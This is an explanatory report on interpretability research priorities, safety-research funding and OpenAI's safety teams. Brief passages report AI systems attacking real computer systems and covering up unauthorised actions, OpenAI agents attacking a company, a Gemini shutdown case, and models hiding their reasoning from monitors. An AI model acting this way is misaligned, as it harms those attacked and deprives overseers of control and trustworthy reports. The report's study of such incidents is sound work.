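How well this works depends on how early people can recognise a good idea. Suppose one direction in ten is good, a full project takes 26 weeks, and a team has two years. If the team completes every project, it can try four directions and expect 0.4 successes. Suppose instead that it checks each direction after two weeks and continues only if the results look promising, as they do for 10% of the bad directions.

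| Chance that a good direction looks promising after two weeks | Directions tried | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 19 | 1.1 |
| 18% | 23 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 24 | 0.2 |

The check almost triples the number of successes if most good ideas show promise early, but halves it if good ideas look no better than bad ones after two weeks. Google DeepMind accepts that some of the most important discoveries may come from ideas that take longer to show promise, and its researchers disagree about how much effort such ideas deserve. It still recommends spending less time on open-ended work, because it suspects that people do too much of it for enjoyment.

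Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic worked with looser limits at the time. For one project, the researchers started by asking what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. They spent a month or two trying things without a definite goal. They found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character, and only afterwards asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak. Two weeks and one extension might not have been enough for this work. Google DeepMind thought Lindsey's team could reasonably explore for longer because it had unusually good judgement and was among the first to examine the internals of each new Claude model.

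### Anthropic's team follows a year later

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. It had concentrated on a long-term attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading what a model writes while it works on a problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's thinking stays internal, developers will need monitors that read its internal activity. Google DeepMind's advice to try the simplest method first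 also has limits here. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain the shutdown case, but it will not reveal a motive that a model never writes down.

A second reason is that there are now real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Developers have to find out why and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on the model's internal reasoning at the time.

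The team also wants to know why alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic wants to predict such failures before it trains a model.

All three are reasons to think short-term work has become more valuable, but they don't show that fully understanding networks is impossible or less useful than before. A company with enough researchers could respond by enlarging its interpretability team and keeping the long-term programme.

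Anthropic still does some basic science, mainly on how models think and how training generalises, and it continues to develop general methods. In October, it described an improvement to its Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each later number in the model's computation changes when an earlier one changes slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many places in a text, and some of them contribute mostly noise. The improved version groups similar patterns of activity, makes a separate table for each group and learns how much weight to give each table. In practice, it mostly learns to ignore the bad tables. It is better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A tool like this could soon be useful in a monitor and also help with basic research, so the 6-to-18-month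 limit still leaves room for some foundational work.

### The case for curiosity

Richard, the first commenter on Google DeepMind's post, objected to its whole approach to choosing projects. He argued that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that people can rarely predict their uses. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years.

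He distinguished engineering, which tries to make models somewhat safer with whatever works, from science, which might explain something fundamental about intelligence. He thought a scientific solution would also let people know beforehand that it would work, while with engineering they would be relying on luck. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from step-by-step improvement, and that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety.

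Research without a predictable use can be extremely valuable, as Newton's and Darwin's was, but their examples don't establish how often this happens, because nobody remembers the curious people who found nothing. Their ideas also had decades to spread, and alignment researchers may not have that long. A third commenter pointed out that curiosity had helped create the problem, since for many years it was a main motive for building more capable AI.

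David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, used a different example in his reply, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He compares today's researchers to the glassmakers of Venice, who were making spectacles by 1600. In 1609, Galileo ground lenses from Venetian glass to build a telescope and impressed the city's senators by spotting ships fifty miles away. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a similar chance to learn what thinking is, because it is the first intelligence besides our own that they can take apart.

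A reader pointed out that Galileo had a specific aim, which was to help settle whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and Bau revised his essay to include this. The example fits Google DeepMind's advice fairly well. Practical work had already produced the lenses, Galileo built his first telescope within days, and his observations could support or contradict a specific theory. The example is weaker support for a programme that needs years of work before its first observation.

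Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding more directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks methods that only seem to work may fail without warning when AI changes, and that someone who knows why a method works is more likely to foresee the failure. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run step by step instead of guessing at the fault and printing out a few values at a time.

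Gao agrees that research needs feedback, but he thinks ambitious research can provide it. Researchers can replace part of a network's activity with the activity their explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the network performs. They can also switch off everything outside the mechanism they claim to have found and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and have plenty of room to improve.

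Gao also reports measurable progress. In 2022, researchers used more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, to explain one simple behaviour of a small language model. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is not entirely fair, because his team trained new models designed to be easy to understand. Gao's next target is a fully understood version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

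A reader doubted that Gao's final goal was possible. The reader argued that being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it, and that a large model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. If Gao would accept answers that were only more reliable, the reader saw little difference between his approach and Google DeepMind's.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises proxy tasks from the other direction. Studying a model's internal activity takes extra work, and on a proxy task it competes with methods that skip that work. Researchers will therefore keep the methods that raise a score, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model. This is a real danger when the task is to change a model's behaviour, but less of one when the task is to predict something that only a correct explanation would reveal. Google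 DeepMind counts both as proxy tasks.

### Whether networks are easier to understand than researchers thought

Most SAE research relied on the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, called superposition, and that researchers must therefore separate the concepts before studying them.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its original evidence. Cammarata had worked on early interpretability research at OpenAI and had since become pessimistic about understanding models in detail. The standard example of superposition was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from the 2010s, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*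 (2026).

Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames the model's design and the weak tools of the time. After later improvements to the design, with size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

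*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises further evidence from a second Goodfire post. Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Automatically written descriptions of neurons also helped to predict the neurons' behaviour. testingthewaters found the work careful, but noted that outsiders can't tell whether the methods apply to the leading companies' own models, whose designs are secret.

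In November, Anthropic researchers reached a related result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still represent different concepts on different occasions. But it comes from a team that had spent years working on SAEs, which makes Cammarata's essay harder to dismiss as one enthusiast's interpretation of old images.

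Other researchers, including Nanda, had doubts about the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and thought it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts had defended the field against its critics the year before, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture.

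Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Knowing what a neuron responds to is only the first step towards knowing what the network does with it. If a behaviour depends on ten neurons, and researchers can interpret 90% of neurons, they can interpret all ten only about 35% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. They still have to work out how the ten combine. Google DeepMind's researchers had earlier suggested that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Cammarata's results might mean that there is more clear structure than people thought, but that the messy part is just as large.

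A low average error can also hide the rare behaviour that ARC is trying to estimate. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, testers need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to avoid these trials by calculating the probability from the model's structure. ARC would watch structure form during training, use it to improve a mathematical estimate of how often the model will fail, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The plan is a long way from use on a real system, but Winer reports that over the past 15 months it has produced many specific technical problems, and that solving them has clarified the plan. ARC's foundational programme has therefore continued while getting regular feedback.

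If Cammarata is mostly right, researchers spent several years building tools to untangle networks that were not badly tangled. They could return to studying neurons directly, as they did in 2020, with AI agents to run the experiments. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, so it is too early for a funder to plan on it. A sensible next step would be to run the kind of test Google DeepMind recommends, such as checking whether neurons detect a planted goal better than a linear probe does.

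### Three reasons that lead to different policies

People who want shorter projects often give several reasons together, but a funder has to separate them, because they support different decisions.

If a funder is moving to shorter-term work because AGI may be near, it should cut any project that will finish too late, however well the project is going. This applies equally to ARC's mathematics and to SAEs. The decision should also change with the forecasts. A funder who accepts Ord's dates can still pay for a five-year programme, and an agreement to slow AI development would make such programmes more attractive to everyone.

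If the reason for moving to shorter-term work is that feedback improves research, funders don't need to shorten the programme. They can promise five years' money and ask for a measurable result every few months, along with an account of what would make the team change direction. This would be good advice even if AGI were certain to arrive in 2060. Gao and Google DeepMind both accept it, so it isn't a reason to choose either full understanding or more practical goals over the other.

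Disappointment with SAEs justifies moving money away from them, but the money could go to another long-term programme, such as direct study of neurons or Gao's simplified models. A funder would need evidence that several different approaches had failed before concluding that long-term interpretability research is a bad investment in general, and so far most of the disappointing results concern SAEs and closely related tools.

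The argument based on feedback has the best support, including Google DeepMind's own experience with SAEs. The argument based on AGI being near is only as strong as the forecasts behind it, but after this year's changes a funder can hardly ignore those forecasts.

A group outside the AI companies also has less reason to copy these two teams. Anthropic and Google DeepMind can examine new models before anyone else and have real incidents to explain, so short-term work suits them unusually well. Google DeepMind thinks its approach suits outsiders too, because simple methods need little computing power. But Cotton-Barratt's argument that work is worth more where fewer people are doing it also applies here. In 2025, Google DeepMind said it couldn't tell whether too many people were working on full reverse-engineering. Anthropic's team has since put less of its effort into that work, so one more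 researcher doing it probably adds more than before.

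## Who pays for the research, and what companies leave unfunded

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have put less effort into fully reverse-engineering networks. That research is as valuable to everyone else as it was before, but somebody else now has to pay for it. Economists explained around 1960 why companies tend to leave such research to others. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson argued that nobody can predict where basic research will prove useful, and that much of the benefit goes to other companies and industries. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow added that companies avoid research because it may fail, and that they find it hard to sell what they learn because a buyer can't judge an idea without hearing it and has no need to pay afterward.

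### What a company gains from safety research

Suppose a project costs *C*, takes *t* years and has a chance *p* of success. Success is worth *V* to the world, and the company that paid keeps a share *k* of that. If the company wants a yearly return of *r*, it gains by funding the project when:

*p* × *k* × *V* / (1 + *r*)^*t* > *C*

For the world as a whole, *k* is 1. The table compares two invented projects that each cost $100 million and would each be worth $2 billion, with *r* at 15%.

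| Project | Years | Chance of success | Share the company keeps | Value to the company | Value to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves a product | 1 | 80% | 30% | $417 million | $1,391 million |
| Foundational | 5 | 40% | 5% | $20 million | $398 million |

The company will pay for the first project and turn down the second, although the second's value to the world is four times its cost. Training that makes a chatbot more helpful or harder to misuse is like the first project, because customers notice the difference within months. A theory of agency is like the second, because if it ever works, every developer can read the papers.

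Much of the value of safety research also comes from preventing disasters, and shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. If its models caused $15 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the loss.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. It suggests other uses for the company's new charitable fund, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits. This division fits Nelson's argument, but it leaves open how much Anthropic would spend on safety research that had no for-profit value.

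Nelson made an exception for large companies with many products, which have more reason to pay for basic research because they can use more of what it turns up. The leading AI developers fit that description fairly well, since there are only a few of them and a general-purpose model can benefit from almost any finding. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published years of interpretability research that their rivals could read. If the theory is right, these companies still underinvest in foundational work, though they do fund some of it.

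### Why AI companies pay for some of it anyway

California's law SB 53 applies to all five large developers that Arb Research compared, and the European Union's code of practice covers at least part of the work of four of them. Rules like these require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which creates steady demand for testing and monitoring. They create little demand for theoretical research, because a company can comply without it.

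Reputation may give developers a reason to fund safety research, because customers and governments may avoid a developer whose models misbehave. Investors, however, may penalise caution. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts might judge Anthropic slow and too cautious if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, even if Anthropic had made the right decision.

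**Recruitment.** Good AI researchers can easily find another job, so they have a say in what they work on. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." A company that closes its interpretability group may lose people it wanted to keep for other projects. That risk probably protects basic science better than regulation does, but only the kinds that researchers like.

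A company may also fund safety research out of conviction. Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for the industry. In October he listed steps he considered commercially costly, including support for SB 53, strong biological safeguards and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that they were costly but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. The steps are good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety. But most of them concern policy or current models, so they are weak evidence that it will pay for research with no foreseeable use.

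OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). This is closer to the kind of funding Nelson and Arrow thought companies would avoid, though the sum is very small for OpenAI. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that no single organisation can make AGI safe, and that it wants to support ideas people can pursue outside the leading companies.

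### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Companies are most willing to pay for safety research that improves their products. One objection to funding such research at all is capability spillover, where safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or more useful. If this spillover brings AGI closer, everyone else has less time to prepare.

Even a small acceleration could mean losing a lot of safety research. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety. If one project brings AGI forward by a week, the field loses a week of work from each of them, or about 21 researcher-years, which is roughly what a team of ten does in two years. The objection also applies more strongly to early research, because companies have ten years to use a result in products if it is published ten years before AGI.

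Preference learning is the best-documented case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the full-sized version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A method that Paul Christiano and his colleagues had developed for alignment did more for users than a hundredfold increase in size. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success, which drew a great deal of money and many competitors into AI.

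Christiano replied to critics in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. (The method is usually called RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, so companies would soon have built useful assistants without his research. OpenAI's results partly support him. Its models trained only to imitate did better than plain GPT-3, but not as well as those also trained on preferences.

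He also argued that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then more abrupt once they realised what the models could do. Researchers also learned from preference learning how training on human approval goes wrong, as it did with GPT-2's summaries.

Christiano had led the original work, so he was not a neutral judge. His first reply is convincing that useful chatbots would have arrived without it, but less convincing about when. By the calculation above, a delay of even a few months would have been very valuable unless the more abrupt progress he feared outweighed the benefit, but nobody can measure either effect now.

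There is less evidence in the dispute over interpretability. In 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues at Stanford designed H3, an alternative to the transformer. They tested early designs on small artificial tasks, one of which came from Anthropic's research on induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Critics of open publication cite this as a case where understanding networks helped someone build a better one. The usual reply is that such cases are rare, and that developers improve their models mostly through trial and error and more computing power. H3 did not replace the transformer. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued for publishing by default, except when results look unusually useful for capabilities.

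That reply would be weaker if interpretability research succeeded. Someone who could read a network's mechanisms well enough to find a hidden goal could probably also find out why the network fails at a task, and fix it. Researchers could keep their work secret, but then, as at MIRI, other researchers couldn't learn from it.

The objection is now somewhat weaker for small groups outside the companies. In 2017 few people were working on how to make language models follow instructions, so one good idea could change the field's direction. AI developers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year and use AI systems to search for improvements, so a nonprofit's interpretability paper adds very little to that work.

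Spillover still gives a philanthropist a reason to be selective. Companies will usually pay for safety research that improves their products, so a donor who funds more of it adds little and may also speed up AI. Work with little product value, such as ARC's attempt to calculate the chance of a rare catastrophic failure, is less prone to both problems. Low spillover alone doesn't make research worth funding, though, because useless research has none either.

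### What funders spent in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. It reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

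It gives two reasons for the increase. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and new donors may soon have money for the field. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so it argues that money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

Totals for the same funder differ depending on what they count. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the donation platform Manifund, lists a 2025 total of $409 million for Coefficient Giving. That figure combines two of the funder's funds, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's public database omits some of its largest 2026 grants.

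| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | Over $1bn | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | Manifund's estimate for "AI resilience", which includes biological and cyber defence |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Money it directs for donors; the 2026 figure is an earlier target |
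| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommended grants, most of them on AI |
| UK Alignment Project | £15m | £27m | Size of the whole fund, not yearly spending |
| Goodfire's investors | $50m | $150m | Share purchases in one interpretability company |

Manifund lists thirteen philanthropic funders. Their figures add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, although some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Much of the increase is money promised for later years, so actual spending will rise more slowly.

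The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest funder to assess because nobody outside it can yet tell how much it will spend on alignment. It said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list. It has three publicly named staff working on AI resilience and no way to apply for safety funding. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, but that figure covers all its programmes, including medical research.

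**Public programmes.** The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with a little over £15 million and has grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Companies and private donors supply part of this, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round, and 60 won grants, in fields from learning theory to economics. One team of economists is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems aligned, and two Stanford physicists are trying to make training outcomes more predictable. Companies have little reason to pay for research on general questions like these.

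The sums are small. £27 million is about $36 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving awarded a single nonprofit, Redwood Research, in November 2025. Another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays university teams about $1.5 million each for work on interpretability, control and related subjects.

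**Private capital.** Goodfire, where Nick Cammarata works, sells interpretability as a way to debug and design AI models. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Cammarata's research on neurons is open to anyone, so private investors have paid for some basic science, at least while it attracts customers and recruits. But the investors will want a return, which they could get by selling the company, perhaps to OpenAI.

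### How many people, and how large a share

McAleese's total of 1,100 people included about 600 in technical research. A broader definition gives a larger number, since Arb Research counted more than 500 people working on iterative alignment alone, many of whom do ordinary product work. A fair estimate for 2025 is between 600 and 1,200 technical researchers. The number has surely grown since, but probably by less than philanthropic funding, which has tripled.

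This year's $1.85 billion is about $1.7 million for each of the 1,100 people, many of whom already receive a company salary. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own staff's time is the main limit on its work. It is also encouraging its strongest grantees to spend more on computing power and on salaries that compete with the AI companies', both of which can use up a lot of money without adding researchers.

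PierreChuzeville's model, in which the field could use only $0.92 billion well in 2028, already looks out of date. Either the field can use more money well than PierreChuzeville estimated, or funders are now paying for weaker projects. Two years of results from the large new grants should show which explanation is right.

The $1.85 billion of philanthropic money on Manifund's list is small next to the companies' budgets. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it takes in $1.85 billion in about ten days. SAN reported before the flotation that Anthropic was spending almost all of its revenue on research and development, and that its leaders expected this share to fall to 65%. At the third quarter's rate, 65% of revenue would be $44 billion a year, and the philanthropic total is 4% of that. Google DeepMind's reported spending for 2024 was £1.3 billion, but Arb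 Research notes that this leaves out most of the cost, such as the computing power for Gemini.

A company could therefore match all philanthropic funding for safety with a small part of its budget. If Anthropic spent 3% of $44 billion on safety, that would be $1.3 billion. Outsiders don't know the actual share. Arb Research's upper limit of 5% for safety staff would mean fewer than 265 of Anthropic's current 5,300 employees, but the company may divide its computing power quite differently.

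In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

No large developer appears to have adopted the target, and the staff shares that Arb Research found a year and a half later were far below it. A third of $44 billion would be nearly $15 billion a year from one company, about eight times the philanthropic total. The field doesn't have enough people to spend that much well, although much of it could go to computing power for large experiments and for AI systems that do research. A company could also reach a third partly by relabelling existing work, since preference learning is both safety research and product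 development. The proposal would be more useful with a separate minimum for work that no product team wants.

### What Anthropic's flotation may change

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares, describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The duty protects directors who spend money on safety, but it does not specify how much they must spend.

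Outside investors will have little power to cut Anthropic's safety spending. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So the size of the safety budget depends mainly on the founders. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

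Anthropic can afford long-term research. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before its IPO, which raised another $81.3 billion. But it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, so safety researchers will be competing with the company's growth plans for resources.

The flotation may do more for outside researchers than for those inside. Canelakes describes three sources of donations:

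| Source | Approximate value | Earliest large payments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own fund, with 5% of its shares | $74bn at $87.64 a share | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $76bn at $95 a share | Spring 2027 for many employees |
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112bn at the $83 flotation price | Partly spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

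The co-founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the S-1 calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give the tax benefit immediately but set no deadline for passing the money on. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

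Most of this money will go to other causes, such as global health. At Canelakes's price of $87.64, the fund and the employees' shares together are worth about $144 billion. If donors spent that evenly over ten years, giving 1% to AI safety would provide $144 million a year, and giving 10% would provide $1.44 billion a year, nearly doubling the field's present total. Either sum would start to arrive in 2027 at the earliest, which may be too late if Lifland and colleagues are right.

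TNW points to a further weakness in philanthropic funding. When Redwood Research helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, it relied on philanthropic money that came mostly from Facebook shares. The next wave of such money will come from shares in the companies under investigation. If those shares lose value, perhaps because of an accident, there will be less money to find out what went wrong. Grantees may also hesitate to criticise a company whose staff fund them.

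Some funders have tried to stay financially independent of AI companies. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient Giving now gives away the shares it receives when it invests in AI businesses, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

### Who can pay for five years

A researcher planning a five-year programme needs funding that lasts all five years, but hardly any funder offers a grant that long.

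| Kind of funder | Usual commitment | Prospects for a five-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | No fixed term | Ample money, but priorities can change at any time |
| Coefficient Giving | Two or three years | Good, if it renews the grant |
| OpenAI Foundation | Not yet known | Ample money, but no record |
| Government programmes | Often one or two years; ARIA's run longer | Poor within a single grant |
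| Smaller funds | Six months to three years, with rare exceptions | Poor without a second funder |
| Venture investors | Until the next funding round or a sale | Depends on revenue |

If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, a five-year programme on one-year grants needs four renewals and has a 41% chance of getting them all. The chance is 64% with two-year grants, which need two renewals, and 80% with three-year grants, which need one. AI Forge's one-year awards therefore suit a self-contained project much better than work on a new theory. A call for research on groups of AI agents, supported jointly by Google DeepMind, ARIA and Schmidt Sciences, offers one or two years of funding.

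Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. It has funded both before, so they can realistically hope for renewal.

Small funders can shut down. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and its managers closed it in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowships, one of the few kinds of support that last about five years.

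A few commitments are longer. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years. The chip maker Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, but no money for salaries.

Having several funders gives some protection. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that the research nonprofit's 2025 commitments came from five principal supporters, so it could survive losing one.

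Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, has only one funder for now. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Of the $160 million, $108 million is certain, and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The $108 million would last five years at $21.6 million a year, but Resolution is hiring quickly, pays well above nonprofit rates and plans to use a lot of computing power, so it will probably need new money sooner. It hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show that people and AI systems can make progress on alignment theory together.

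## How OpenAI has organised and reorganised its safety teams

OpenAI can fund a five-year safety programme without help from a foundation. In July 2023 it announced a four-year programme, but it closed the team responsible ten months later. It has since closed two more teams with broad, long-term tasks, and whether it has closed another is disputed. Staff from these teams often moved elsewhere in the company, so a team's research sometimes continued after the team closed.

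| Group | Dates | Task | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early safety researchers | Until about the end of 2020 | Learning from human preferences, interpretability | Partly to Anthropic, partly to a new alignment team |
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Other teams |
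| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | Other teams |
| Preparedness | From October 2023; status disputed since July 2026 | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Separate leads for each kind of risk |
| Safety Systems | Since 2023 | Releasing models safely | Under a head of research and safety since July 2026 |

### The researchers who founded Anthropic

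OpenAI's early safety researchers worked on learning from human preferences and on the Circuits articles about interpretability. Dario Amodei, then vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, including Chris Olah, who had led the Circuits work. Paul Christiano left soon afterwards and started the Alignment Research Center.

Olah's programme continued at Anthropic because enough of the people running it stayed together, and it contributed to the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost five years later. Preference learning continued at OpenAI, where Jan Leike took over alignment research in 2021, and it reached customers as InstructGPT within about a year. OpenAI therefore kept the research with an obvious commercial use and lost much of the slower research. But Olah and his colleagues chose to leave, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have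 kept funding their work.

### What Superalignment set out to do

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, led the Superalignment team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive before 2030. Its existing alignment methods depended on people judging a model's behaviour, and it did not expect people to be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves.

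The plan was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to run it on a large scale. OpenAI divided the work into three tasks:

- Train the AI researcher, using other AI systems to help judge work that people find hard to assess.
- Check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity.
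- Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and see whether the checks catch them.

OpenAI would not count the problem as solved until it had evidence that could convince other machine learning and safety researchers. Leike said most of his previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

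By December 2023, OpenAI had replaced its trust and safety division with three teams (techyes, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, 2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed the models' risks, and Superalignment was responsible for systems that did not exist yet.

Superalignment's best-known result came that month. Its researchers had a weak model label training examples for GPT-4, a much stronger one. After training on these imperfect labels, GPT-4 still outperformed the weak model. When the weak model was about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its automated researchers the same problem, with the same measure of success. The work therefore became useful to another company about 28 months later, when AI agents could attempt the problem themselves.

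In June 2024, a month after the team closed, OpenAI also published a paper on a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Its lead author, Leo Gao, was still studying interpretability at OpenAI in late 2025. At least one line of foundational research therefore outlasted the team, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much larger that research would have been if Superalignment had continued.

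### The promise of 20% of computing power

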